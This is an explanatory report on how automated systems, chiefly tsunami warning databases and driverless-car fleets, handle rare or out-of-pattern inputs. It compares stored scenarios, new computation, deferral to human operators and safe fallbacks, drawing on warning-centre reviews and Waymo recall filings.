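# When automated systems should defer to human operators on rare, out-of-pattern inputs

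## Rare inputs and the four ways to respond to them

Automated systems now make many decisions that people once made. Computers at warning centres estimate tsunami heights, driverless cars choose lanes, classifiers label medical scans, and AI agents edit company files. Most inputs to such a system resemble the ones its designers planned for or trained it on, but a few do not. For those few, the system can produce its own answer anyway or defer, which means passing the decision to a person. That person is the operator, who may work in the same control room or on another continent.

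A system that defers too rarely acts on bad answers, while one that defers too often overloads its operators with questions it could have settled itself. Research on when to defer comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and from machine learning. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the machine learning work back to papers from 1970.

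### Rare, ambiguous and out of pattern

A machine that reads addresses and sorts letters may receive one letter a year for a research station in Antarctica. That input is rare, but the designers foresaw it and the machine's address table holds the right route. Every day the machine also receives postcodes in which a handwritten digit could be a 1 or a 7. These are familiar but ambiguous. A letter addressed in an alphabet that appeared nowhere in the training data is out of pattern, which means that it differs from the stored scenarios or training data in a way that matters for the right response. Almost every input is new in some respect, so novelty alone does not make an input out of pattern. For example, the machine may never have received a lime-green envelope before, but it can still send it to the right street.

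Hendrickx and colleagues formalize the last two cases. Their model has a predictor, which computes an answer h(x) for an input x, and a rejector, which either lets that answer through or replaces it with a symbol meaning "no prediction". An ideal rejector would reject whenever the distance between h(x) and the true answer exceeded a chosen tolerance. The true answer isn't available when the rejector runs, so a real rejector has to estimate the risk from something else. Hendrickx and colleagues call it ambiguity rejection when the model cannot recover the right answer in some region of inputs, and novelty rejection when the input is too unlike the training examples. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses the same division.

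Ambiguity and novelty call for different remedies. More training data often does nothing for ambiguity, because the classes overlap or because the model has the wrong form, such as a straight line where the true boundary curves. A million more postcodes will not make a smudged 7 legible. But training on a few thousand envelopes in the new alphabet might well resolve the novelty.

Rare inputs are not necessarily unlike the training data, and common inputs can be, so a designer cannot judge how dangerous an input is by how often it occurs. Machine-learning researchers usually call inputs unlike the training data "out-of-distribution", but Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that the field has no agreed, precise definition of the term. They note that a model can fail on rare inputs even when the world has not changed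 since training, because a finite sample held too few of them. A model can also fail on common inputs, as when a delivery drone whose vision software learned from daytime pictures flies at night.

### The four responses

The system can search a scenario database for the stored scenario closest to the event. Engineers work out each scenario in advance and save it with its predicted outcome or a chosen response. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *TSUNAMI Warning System* (2006) describes a database built from about 100,000 simulated cases. After a large earthquake, the software searches it by location and magnitude and retrieves wave heights and arrival times for 66 stretches of coast. The agency uses stored results to save time. Waves can reach land within a few minutes, and the agency issues its first warning in about three, according to its *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013).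 The Independent reported that a conventional calculation from scratch could take about 30 minutes on a standard computer.

This response depends on coverage, the share of real inputs for which the database holds an adequate scenario. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) observes that learning methods built like a lookup table have no response to an input that training did not include. A nearest-match search, by contrast, always returns a scenario, however distant. It also needs accurate measurements, and those used for the first warning of the 2011 Tohoku tsunami were far too low.

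A second response is to work out a new answer, either with a simulation run on the spot or with a learned model. The Independent described an early example of a learned model for tsunamis. Researchers trained it on more than 3,000 simulated events, tested it on 480 others and on three real tsunamis, and cut the calculation to under a second. This removes the delay, but the answer now depends on whether the patterns the model learned in training hold for the new case. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that may learn to identify cooking utensils partly by the kitchen behind them, and then misidentify a pan on a sofa.

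Deferring to an operator works only if a capable person is free in time. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, insist that people must have both the ability and the time to intervene. The need for time is easy to overlook when one group of operators serves many machines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 driverless cars. That works as long as few cars need help at once, but many needed it when a blackout put out traffic lights across San Francisco.

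The remaining option is a safe fallback, a preset action that limits harm without solving the problem. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated vehicles, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that a driverless vehicle should reach when circumstances exceed its design. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of an Aurora truck pulling safely off the freeway if no remote specialist answers. The Japanese agency's fallback is to issue a warning based on the largest earthquake expected in the area, or on a predefined maximum, when its staff suspect that the first magnitude estimate is too low. The warning describes the coming waves as "Huge" instead of giving a figure in metres.

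A fallback is useful only to the extent that its default action is harmless. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants and flight decks, recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutdown is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight cannot simply shut down. Bainbridge argued that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Stopping a car can also be dangerous, depending on where it stops. Waymo has built a tool that lets a remote agent prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph out of a lane on a high-speed road and onto the shoulder, though by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

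In practice, systems combine these responses. When a car made by Motional meets confusing traffic controls at a pick-up point, it first stops (a fallback), then makes its own plan (a new answer) and sends it to a remote agent with a description of the scene (a deferral).

### What the operator does

"Deferring to a human" can mean giving that person very different jobs. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of shared control back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Four roles cover most deferred decisions, and the driverless-vehicle industry has examples of all four. Seven companies described their practices in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026.

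The operator's smallest role is to confirm a proposed action. Motional's agents do this when they approve the car's plan, although they can also suggest another. In the next role, the operator answers a question and leaves the action to the machine. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a construction site with an odd arrangement of traffic cones, where an agent answers the car's query about which lane the cones close. An operator may also choose the action, as agents at the robotaxi company Zoox do when they suggest a path for the vehicle to follow. In the largest role, the operator takes control. Karen Steakley of Tesla told Markey that remote staff may drive a car directly as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph and never exceeding 10 mph.

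Most of the industry does not use that last role. AVSC defines remote assistance as guiding a vehicle from a distance without directly controlling it. BSI (2023), the British standards body, likewise defines it as giving information or advice in response to particular events, and excludes the driving itself, the fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, thinks the important question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination, not how the role is labeled. He is right about the test of safety, since a wrong answer about the cones can send a car into a closed lane even when nobody is driving it remotely. The roles still matter to a designer because a person can answer a question from a few seconds of video, but driving requires a continuous picture and a fast link.

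People disagree about whether the human or the machine should have the final say. At Waymo, Zoox and Aurora, the vehicle's software checks an operator's advice against its own sensors and can reject it. Jalaeian and colleagues argue that people must be able to take full control because they are accountable for the outcome. They cite the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down against the pilots' efforts in two crashes that killed 346 people. The disagreement may come partly from where the operator sits. A pilot can feel the aircraft move, while a remote operator relies on a video feed that may be out of date, and a cyclist may have entered the proposed path since. Letting the machine reject advice therefore makes more sense with a remote operator, at least for preventing collisions, but less sense when the sensors it uses to check the advice are faulty.

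Users of software agents have similar roles under other names. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user directs everything (the paper calls this user an "operator", a different sense from the one used in this report). At successively higher levels, the user is a collaborator, who shares the work and can take it over at any point; a consultant, who supplies expertise and preferences; an approver, who hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent; and an observer, who has activity logs and an emergency off switch. The paper warns that approvers may lose interest and give meaningless approvals. The same risk applies to any operator whose job is to confirm a system's decisions.

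### Stored answers against human judgement

Bainbridge wrote that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but do worse under it. That is probably the best argument for stored scenarios, which let people exercise their judgement in advance. Specialists can spend weeks simulating a single earthquake, comparing the simulation with historical records and correcting it before any lives depend on it. During the event, the computer only has to search the stored scenarios. The same measurements always produce the same warning, and investigators can later establish which scenario the software selected. An official who had to reason from scratch in the first three minutes could hardly do as well. Bainbridge also wrote that when designers can specify a decision completely, a computer makes it faster, takes more variables into account and applies the criteria more exactly.

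The argument for human judgement is that people can handle situations nobody specified in advance. Jalaeian and colleagues maintain that automation cannot reliably detect when it is mismatched with the world, so someone else has to notice. If mud covers a car's sensors, the software may register obstacles on a clear road, while a person looking at the image recognises the mud. People also have everyday knowledge that no engineer programmed in, for instance that a road crew has probably left its cones out by mistake. Jalaeian and colleagues set this out in fourteen design rules, which they based on a review of 120 articles and comments from practitioners, and they call for empirical tests.

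An operator does better than the system only by having something it lacks, such as another source of information, relevant experience or more time. Hendrickx and colleagues note that an input can be ambiguous because the data omit a feature that would resolve it. If a digit in a postcode is smudged, for example, an operator may be able to look up the street name and see which postcode fits. Without that information, the operator would be guessing too.

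### Bainbridge's ironies

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, observed that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it. Bainbridge had described the awkward consequences for operators in 1983. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, which tends to include the hardest.

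Meanwhile, the operator loses the ability to do these tasks. Manual skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and sets it oscillating, and months of watching a screen can make an experienced operator perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also lose knowledge of the process, since people recall best what they use often and learn it properly only through practice with feedback. They also need a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get one, but somebody summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. Yet an alarm usually means that something is already wrong, so the person taking over ought to be more skilled and less busy than average.

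She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. But training has limits, because no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She recommended teaching general strategies for such cases, and remarked that it is ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence.

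The paper is an argument supported by scattered studies, and it doesn't quantify the loss of skill. It has lasted anyway, and Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) returned to it in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, using case studies from three domains to find where the ironies persisted. Driverless cars show at least the first half of the pattern, in which operators lose routine practice. Samuel Wempe of Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026, after the cars became better at changing lanes and steering around things. The remote agents have largely lost one routine kind of request, and some practice with it.

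Sharing operators across many cars reduces the problem. In the plants Bainbridge described, one crew watched one process and might wait months for a fault. An operator who takes requests from thousands of cars may handle many odd scenes in a shift, and Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms gain plenty of experience. But sharing operators only helps with events that are rare for each car and fairly common across the fleet, so it doesn't help with a city-wide blackout or a magnitude 9 earthquake.

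These dependencies suggest a rough order for the designer's tasks. The designer builds the database first, because its coverage determines how many inputs will need anything else. The next step is to match live events to the stored scenarios and detect events that fit none of them, since a nearest-match search returns a result even when nothing fits. Whether an operator should receive those events depends on how well operators judge them, so the designer has to estimate that before setting a deferral rule. The last step is to plan the handover, including its staffing, information and time limits. If operators cannot keep up with the questions the rule sends them, the designer has to change the rule.

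## Building and maintaining a database of precomputed scenarios

The designer first has to choose which events to compute in advance. For tsunami warning, these are hypothetical earthquakes. An earthquake happens when two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault. If the fault is under the sea, the slip can raise or lower the seabed and the water above it. Engineers describe each hypothetical earthquake by its location, depth and magnitude, the fault's compass direction and steepness (its dip), and the distance and angle of the slip. A computer model then calculates how the seabed moves and how the waves cross the ocean, and the engineers store the wave heights and arrival times.

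### Three national databases

Greenslade, Simanjuntak and Allen (2009) describe the design of T2, the second scenario database of the Joint Australian Tsunami Warning Centre, in *An Enhanced Tsunami Scenario Database*. They placed 522 earthquake sources around the Indian and Pacific Oceans and near the South Sandwich Islands, mostly on subduction zones, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides beneath another. They simulated earthquakes of magnitude 7.5, 8.0, 8.5 and 9.0, and gave each magnitude a standard rupture (the area of fault that slips). At magnitude 7.5, the rupture is 100 km long and 50 km wide and slips by 1 m. At 9.0, it is 1,000 km long and 100 km wide and slips by 8.8 m. The database holds 1,865 scenarios rather than the 2,088 that four magnitudes at every source would produce, presumably because a 1,000 km rupture doesn't fit everywhere.

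They also had to choose how long to simulate each tsunami. T2 covers 24 hours, while its predecessor, T1, covered only 10. The extra hours matter because the first wave is not always the highest. When Greenslade and her colleagues simulated a magnitude 9 earthquake in the Bay of Bengal, the highest wave off Perth arrived about 13.5 hours after the earthquake, too late for T1 to have included it. It came seven hours after the first wave, probably because distant coasts or seabed features had reflected it.

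Each record needs values that can be matched against live measurements, as well as the predicted results. GITEWS, a German-Indonesian project, built a database with 4,400 sources along the Sunda Trench off Indonesia. For each scenario, it stored the magnitude, the epicentre and the ground movement that GPS stations should register, along with the wave heights, arrival times and simulated tide-gauge readings. During an event, the warning centre can compare live measurements with the same quantities in each record within seconds.

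Indonesia later extended its coverage to 15 trenches (Handayani, Riyadi and colleagues, 2017, *Extending the database of pre-computed tsunami simulations*). Japan's database is several times larger.

| Country | Stored cases | Earthquakes covered | Magnitudes simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | About 100,000 | Mainly in waters around Japan | 6.2, 6.8, 7.4 and 8.0 (in cases added after 2016) |
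| Indonesia | 17,317 | 15 trenches | 7.0 to 9.0, in steps of 0.2 |
| Australia | 1,865 | 522 sources, mostly in the Indian and Pacific Oceans | 7.5, 8.0, 8.5 and 9.0 |

Japan stores more than 50 times as many tsunami scenarios as Australia, and the distance from earthquakes to the coast probably explains much of the difference. Many Japanese earthquakes rupture close to shore, where a small change in position or depth can alter which towns the waves hit. Most of Australia's tsunami sources lie far from its coast, and Greenslade and colleagues expect the exact length and width of a rupture to make little difference to warnings at long range. Australia can also leave out smaller earthquakes, because they calculated that no earthquake of magnitude 7.0 or below, anywhere in the world, would call for an Australian warning.

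The databases also differ in resolution. The cells in the Australian model are about 3 to 7 km wide, so it predicts waves in deep water, and the warning centre infers the threat to the coast from those predictions. The Indonesian model uses a mesh of triangles that range in size from 20 km in the open ocean to 57 m at their finest.

### Scaling a stored case

T2 has no magnitude 8.1 earthquakes, so the warning centre makes one from a stored 8.0. The method rests on two equations. The seismic moment M₀, a measure of an earthquake's size, is M₀ = μLWu, where μ is the stiffness of the rock, L and W are the length and width of the rupture, and u is the slip. The magnitude is ⅔(log₁₀M₀ − 9.1). If length and width stay the same, a rise in magnitude can come only from more slip, and the slip has to grow by a factor of

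F = 10^(1.5 × (new magnitude − stored magnitude)).

In the deep ocean, wave height is close to proportional to slip, so the centre multiplies every stored wave height by the same factor, F. For a step from magnitude 8.0 to 8.1, F is 1.41. This lets the centre cover twenty magnitudes, from 7.3 to 9.2 in steps of 0.1, by simulating only four.

Scaling a stored scenario fails when it implies an earthquake that could not happen. To turn a magnitude 9.0 into a 9.5, the centre would have to multiply the waves by 5.6, which assumes that the whole fault slipped by nearly 50 m. Only one earthquake of that size is on record, off Chile in 1960, and seismologists put its average slip at 17 to 24 m over a wider rupture. When Greenslade and her colleagues scaled a stored scenario to 9.5 to represent that earthquake, it produced land warnings for almost the entire coast of New South Wales. Scaling only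 to 9.2 matched what happened in Australia much better. They therefore recommend using the 9.2 version for anything larger until someone simulates very large earthquakes directly.

### Why the number of cases multiplies

Scaling handles magnitude with little computation, but no method that simple works for the other parameters, and every parameter the designers vary multiplies the number of simulations. If they choose 1,000 locations, 6 depths and 5 magnitudes, they need 1,000 × 6 × 5 = 30,000 runs. Adding 8 fault directions and 3 dip angles multiplies that by 24, to 720,000. At half an hour per run on one computer, the smaller set would take about 20 months and the larger one about 41 years.

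Engineers can split the runs among many machines, so 720,000 is feasible today. But those parameters still leave out a lot, including how unevenly real faults slip. One reconstruction of the 1960 earthquake has an average slip of 17 m and a peak of 40 m. If the designers divided each fault into ten patches and allowed three amounts of slip in each, every earthquake would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions, and the database would need more than 42 billion runs. Faster computers allow another parameter or two, but each one still multiplies the number of runs.

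Designers therefore fix some parameters at typical values. Every T2 scenario has the same slip angle, and every rupture begins 10 km below the seabed. T1 also fixed the dip at 25°, but T2 uses local estimates, which range from 8° to almost 50°. A fixed value does little harm if real earthquakes stay close to it or if the difference would not change the warning.

Designers can decide which scenarios to simulate by comparing neighbouring ones. Hayashi, Kiyomoto and colleagues (2024) reason in *Modification of the Pre-Computed Tsunami Database for Real-Time Tsunami Forecasting* that a database is efficient when the forecasts from any two adjacent scenarios differ by a similar amount. If two neighbours give almost the same waves, one of them is nearly redundant, while a large difference means that another scenario is needed between them. Handayani and colleagues applied a similar test in Indonesia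 by checking whether neighbouring scenarios led to the same warning level. This measure is more practical because a difference of 10 cm matters only if it changes what people on the coast are told to do.

### What a fixed fault direction cost in 2016

On 22 November 2016, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck off Fukushima, Japan. The database assumed that faults in the area ran roughly north to south, at 180° or 195°, but this one ran at 65°. *平成28年11月22日福島県沖の地震における津波警報等の評価*, the Japan Meteorological Agency's review of its own warnings, describes what followed.

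The agency issued its first bulletin three minutes after the earthquake. The bulletin included a tsunami warning for Fukushima but only an advisory, the lowest level of alert, for Miyagi, the prefecture to the north. About two hours later, a 144 cm wave, the highest any gauge recorded that day, reached Sendai port in Miyagi. The wave had bounced off the Fukushima coast and curved round into Sendai Bay. The agency raised Miyagi to a warning at 08:09, five minutes after the peak. Surveyors later found that water had reached 4.0 m at one beach in the prefecture.

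The agency had other chances to correct the forecast. Its second estimate of the magnitude was lower than the first, so it gave no reason to raise the alert. Offshore instruments registered the tsunami, but the coastal wave heights estimated from their readings stayed below the warning threshold. The stored cases also included a later wave at Sendai, but it was only about as high as the first. When the agency added the 65° direction and repeated the search, the result would have put Miyagi under a warning from the first bulletin.

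The database also assumed reverse faults, in which the rock above the fault moves up, but in this earthquake that rock moved down. Hayashi and colleagues found that this error did not affect the forecast and that the fault's direction was the main cause of the underestimate. Kuramoto, Suppasri and Imamura (2018), in *Summarizing of the Lessons from the 2016 Fukushima Earthquake*, ran 3,168 new simulations and found that even a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in the region could send more than 1 m of water into Sendai port, depending on the fault's direction. The database's designers could not have known that direction mattered a great deal at this port, and the type of movement hardly at all, without varying both.

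To repair the database, the agency searched its catalogue for coastal earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 or more whose direction differed from the stored one by at least 30°. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *量的津波予報システムに新たに追加した津波シナリオ* reports that the search found 93 missing directions. The agency simulated each at 4 magnitudes and 6 depths, which produced 2,232 new cases, only about 2% of the database. It kept the dip and slip angle fixed. Varying the direction everywhere would have multiplied the size of the database, so the agency varied it only where real earthquakes had shown a need. This method misses faults that have not moved since the catalogue began.

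The agency then tested the new cases on 43 past earthquakes near Japan that had led to warnings or advisories. The new cases changed the alert for four of them. The change was right for the 2016 earthquake, but in the other three it would have raised an alert or extended it to more coast, although no gauge in the affected areas recorded a wave above 12 cm. The sample is small, but the upward changes follow from the agency's method. Near the coast, it uses the highest of the nearby stored predictions, so an extra case can raise a forecast but never lower it. Forecasts from a database searched this way become more cautious as it grows, so the people who maintain it have to weigh each addition against the false alarms it will cause.

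### Sources missing from earthquake databases

On 22 December 2018, part of the Anak Krakatau volcano slid into the strait between Java and Sumatra, causing a tsunami that killed more than 400 people. Indonesia had finished extending its database to 17,317 scenarios the year before, but every scenario began with an earthquake, so adding more fault directions would not have helped. The warning procedure also began with an earthquake. Without a large one, staff had nothing to search for, and they issued no warning before the waves arrived.

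On 15 January 2022, the Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai volcano in the South Pacific exploded and sent a pressure wave through the atmosphere, which disturbed the sea as it passed. Changes in sea level reached Japan more than two hours before an ordinary tsunami from Tonga could have arrived. The Japan Meteorological Agency had announced that it expected no damage, and issued a warning only after a gauge in the Amami islands recorded a rise of more than a metre.

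Earthquakes are still the obvious place to start, since Reid and Mooney attribute 80% of recorded tsunamis to them in *Tsunami Occurrence 1900–2020*. But the median height of earthquake tsunamis was just 0.4 m, compared with 4 m for those caused by landslides. The fifth that an earthquake-only database omits therefore includes a disproportionate number of dangerous waves, at least near their source. Adding landslides is hard, because a designer would need to choose each slide's volume, shape, speed and position, and a warning centre would need some way to measure them within minutes. Galán Pérez, Aniel-Quiroga and colleagues simulated more than 5,000 historical earthquakes from around the world for *The TSUSY Database* (2026), but they also left out landslides and volcanoes.

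A second method can partly compensate for scenarios missing from the database. Indonesia runs a simpler, coarser model during the event, which can handle earthquakes outside the stored set. The model still needs a description of the source, so it works better for filling gaps between known kinds of event than for handling a new kind.

### A problem small enough to tabulate

Some problems fit almost completely in a table. ACAS X is a family of systems that tell pilots or uncrewed aircraft how to avoid colliding with other aircraft. In the version for uncrewed aircraft, seven variables describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, and the last instruction given. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) worked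 with a table of about 120 million combinations of these variables. Each entry holds a score for each of five possible instructions: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Engineers fill such a table by dynamic programming. They assign a large penalty to a collision and a small one to disturbing a pilot unnecessarily. Then, working backwards from the end, they calculate the expected penalty of each instruction for each combination, assuming the system chooses the best instructions from then on. In flight, the computer looks up the nearest entries, interpolates between them and picks the instruction with the lowest expected penalty.

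This works because the problem is narrow. Aircraft obey the same physics everywhere, encounters end quickly, and the system has only a few instructions to choose from. But the table is complete only for encounters its variables can describe. A faulty sensor can lead the computer to the wrong entry, and describing several aircraft converging at once would take more variables than the table has.

Engineers who build databases of driving scenarios often work at three levels. They start with a description in words, such as "a car cuts in ahead", then turn it into a set of variables with ranges, and finally pick exact values to simulate. If a cut-in has six variables (the two cars' speeds, the gap between them, the duration of the manoeuvre, the curve of the road and the grip of its surface) and each takes ten values, this one description produces a million cases. Engineers can sample from those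 cases. The harder problem is that nobody has a full list of descriptions, which would have to include a mattress falling off a truck, a parade, and a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

Developers mostly use driving databases to test a car before release, whereas a tsunami centre searches its database during the event. If a driving scenario is missing, nobody has checked how the car would behave in it, but the car may still do the right thing. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken, such as when software misinterprets an unusual scene. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. Developers must reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level and look for unknown ones through road tests and simulation. They do not have to prove that none remain, which would be impossible.

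### Estimating what is missing

Designers can estimate how often types of event missing from the database will occur, even if they cannot list those types. The method comes from Alan Turing's wartime work on codes, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has logged 10,000 unusual events, which engineers have sorted by type. If 120 of the events belong to types that appear only once in the log, the Good–Turing estimate is that about 1.2% (120 / 10,000) of the next unusual events will be of a type not yet in the log.

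This is because an event drawn at random from the log has a 1.2% chance of being the only one of its type, with no match among the other 9,999. The next event on the road is in almost the same position as the drawn event, so the chance that its type is missing from the log is also about 1.2%. The formula requires no assumption about how many types exist or how common each one is.

The figure is useful for planning. If the fleet logs 500 unusual events a day, about six will be new, and a person or system will have to handle them. Repeating the calculation every month shows whether more logging is still reducing the share of new events, which falls slowly when there are very many rare types.

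The estimate assumes that future events come from the same mixture as past ones. That assumption fails whenever a company expands to a new city or starts driving on freeways, or when police adopt a new way of closing roads. The method also treats events as independent. A blackout that affects hundreds of cars in one evening is closer to one event than to hundreds, so counting each car separately makes the log look more complete than it is.

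The estimate also depends on how engineers define a type. If they count every closed lane as one type, few types will appear only once and the estimate will be low, but it will rise if they separate lanes closed by cones from lanes closed by a patrol car. Two events belong to the same type if the same action would be correct for both. The estimate measures only frequency, so the 1.2% could consist of harmless oddities or include a fatal event.

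### Which cases to add, merge or delete

Databases also need pruning, because each case takes time to search and check. Researchers in case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one, found that very large collections could slow a program down more than they helped it. Deleting the least-used cases is the wrong way to prune a database meant for rare events, because a scenario for a magnitude 9 earthquake may go unused for fifty years and then be the only relevant one.

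Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering to Forget*, proposed judging a case by which problems the program could no longer solve without it. They define a case's coverage as the set of problems it can solve (a narrower sense than the one introduced earlier). A case is "pivotal" if no other case can solve the problem it represents, and "auxiliary" if another case covers every problem it covers. The intermediate kinds are "spanning" cases, which link areas that other cases cover, and "support" cases, which come in groups that all do the same job. Smyth and Keane would delete auxiliary cases first, then support cases down to one per group, then spanning cases, and pivotal cases only as a last resort.

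By this standard, a simulation of the 65° fault off Fukushima is pivotal for Sendai, since the cases around it give the wrong alert. A scenario that leads to the same alerts as its neighbour on every stretch of coast is auxiliary. Maintainers can replace an auxiliary scenario with a link to an equivalent one instead of deleting it, as they did in Indonesia. This saves storage and leaves an entry at every point where the software might search.

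The classification depends on knowing which cases can stand in for others, and designers can get that wrong. Before 2016, including a second fault direction off Fukushima might have seemed redundant. Testing whether removing a case would change any warning for past events or a range of hypothetical ones is safer than judging by how similar two cases look.

Stored cases can also be wrong. When Greenslade and colleagues replaced T1 with T2, they corrected an error that had placed T1's sources too far from the trench. Such an error is easy to miss in a database of rare events because there are few real events to check it against. They compared T2 with deep-ocean gauge readings from two real tsunamis. For the magnitude 8.4 Sumatra earthquake of 2007, T2 predicted the height of the first wave very well, while T1 had underestimated it.

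Someone other than the operator who handled the event must approve each change. An improvised answer may have been good enough for that event, but once it is in the database, the system will reuse it without human review. The Japanese agency took its proposed cases to a study group on tsunami forecasting, tested them on past earthquakes, and planned to replace the live database only after it had finished checking the results. Maintainers also need the skills to update the database. Indonesia's extension project included eight workshops so that staff at the national agency could later add scenarios themselves.

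### Adding a response after each failure

Driverless-car companies also learn from events they did not foresee, usually by changing software instead of adding a stored scenario. Waymo went as far as issuing recalls in 2025 and 2026, formally notifying the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and making the repairs through software updates.

In April and May 2026, thirteen Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records the decisions that followed. The Field Safety Committee first restricted freeway driving. Waymo's Safety Board then asked for more information and decided on a recall on June 8. The company began installing new software on June 16 and resumed freeway driving on June 25. The update improved the car's recognition of construction zones, gave them more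 weight relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also arranged for more remote assistance in such cases.

The problem came back in the autumn, when eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the next filing. Cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles marked the closures. Waymo tightened its restrictions on November 6, but three more cars entered a coned-off area on November 9. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports. Waymo stopped freeway trips in the rest of the country and filed a new recall on November 19. It reported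 no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

These counts show that the June update left a good part of the problem unsolved. The update may still have lowered the failure rate, since Waymo's fleet had grown, but nobody outside the company can calculate that rate without the number of closures its cars passed correctly. Road crews can close a freeway lane for construction in many ways, and a response that works for one arrangement of cones and trucks may not work for the next.

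Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over how its cars behave at junctions where a person directs traffic. In May, one of its cars correctly stopped for a police officer's signal. When passing vehicles hid the officer from the car's sensors, the software stopped following the order. Once the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove on and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, according to CNA's *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

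NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a similar earlier failure, in which Waymo cars stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its red lights were still flashing. The technical causes may well have differed, but in both cases the car obeyed an order to stop and then set off before the order had ended. A fix for school buses does not help with police officers unless engineers look for the general rule behind the failure, such as "a stop order holds until someone lifts it". The fix may not have worked even for school buses. CNA reports that NHTSA is investigating it and that most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was in place.

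In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan argues that this sort of trouble is to be expected because driving is partly social. He describes a manoeuvre in which a California patrol car weaves slowly across every lane to hold back traffic. Hogan had never heard of it when he first saw it, but he guessed what the officer wanted and stayed behind. A Waymo car tried to drive past. Hogan expects the company to solve such cases "recall by recall".

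Fixing situations after they appear in the log may work for those that are common across the fleet, since engineers will soon have many examples to test a fix against. It works badly for situations that are rare even across thousands of cars, because the first occurrence may hurt someone. When Waymo filed the November recall, it had no permanent remedy for closed lanes, so it kept its cars off freeways. The company loses rides this way, but the restriction protects against every kind of freeway closure, including those its engineers have not thought of.

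## Matching a live event to a stored scenario

Within a few minutes of an earthquake, a warning centre has rough estimates of where the rupture began, its depth and the earthquake's magnitude. Many stored scenarios can fit those estimates and still predict very different waves. *Handling Uncertainty in Tsunami Early Warning* (Behrens, Klaschka and colleagues, 2008) describes an imaginary magnitude 8.5 earthquake near the Mentawai Islands, which lie off Sumatra opposite the city of Padang. Padang stays almost dry if the seabed rises mostly on the ocean side of the islands, but the tsunami devastates the city if the seabed rises between the islands and the mainland. Both earthquakes can have the same epicentre and magnitude, because a large rupture can spread in different directions from the point where it starts.

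Some centres deal with this ambiguity by picking one scenario. Others combine several, or show a list to the officer on duty.

### The best match

Australia's warning centre uses the single closest scenario in its T2 database. *Model-based tsunami warnings derived from observed impacts* (Allen and Greenslade, 2010) describes how the centre's software turns that scenario into warnings. The software scales the stored waves to the measured magnitude, then takes the 95th percentile of the predicted wave heights in each of 72 coastal zones. It uses this value, which 95% of the heights stay below, because the highest is often an outlier. A zone gets no warning if the value is under 20 cm, a marine warning for dangerous waves and currents from 20 cm, and a warning of flooding on land from 55 cm. The thresholds are low because T2 predicts waves in water deeper than 20 m, and waves grow as they approach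 the shore.

Allen and Greenslade chose the 20 cm threshold using nine past tsunamis. They worked out from tide gauges and news reports which zones should have had a warning each time, then looked for the threshold that came closest to reproducing those warnings. No threshold cleanly separated the zones that needed a warning from those that didn't. In 2006, a tsunami from Java flooded part of Steep Point in Western Australia, probably because the local seabed amplified it. A threshold low enough to catch that case would have put many other zones under needless warnings. For a Sumatran earthquake in 2005, the method made the opposite error and warned three zones in Western Australia that recorded only small disturbances.

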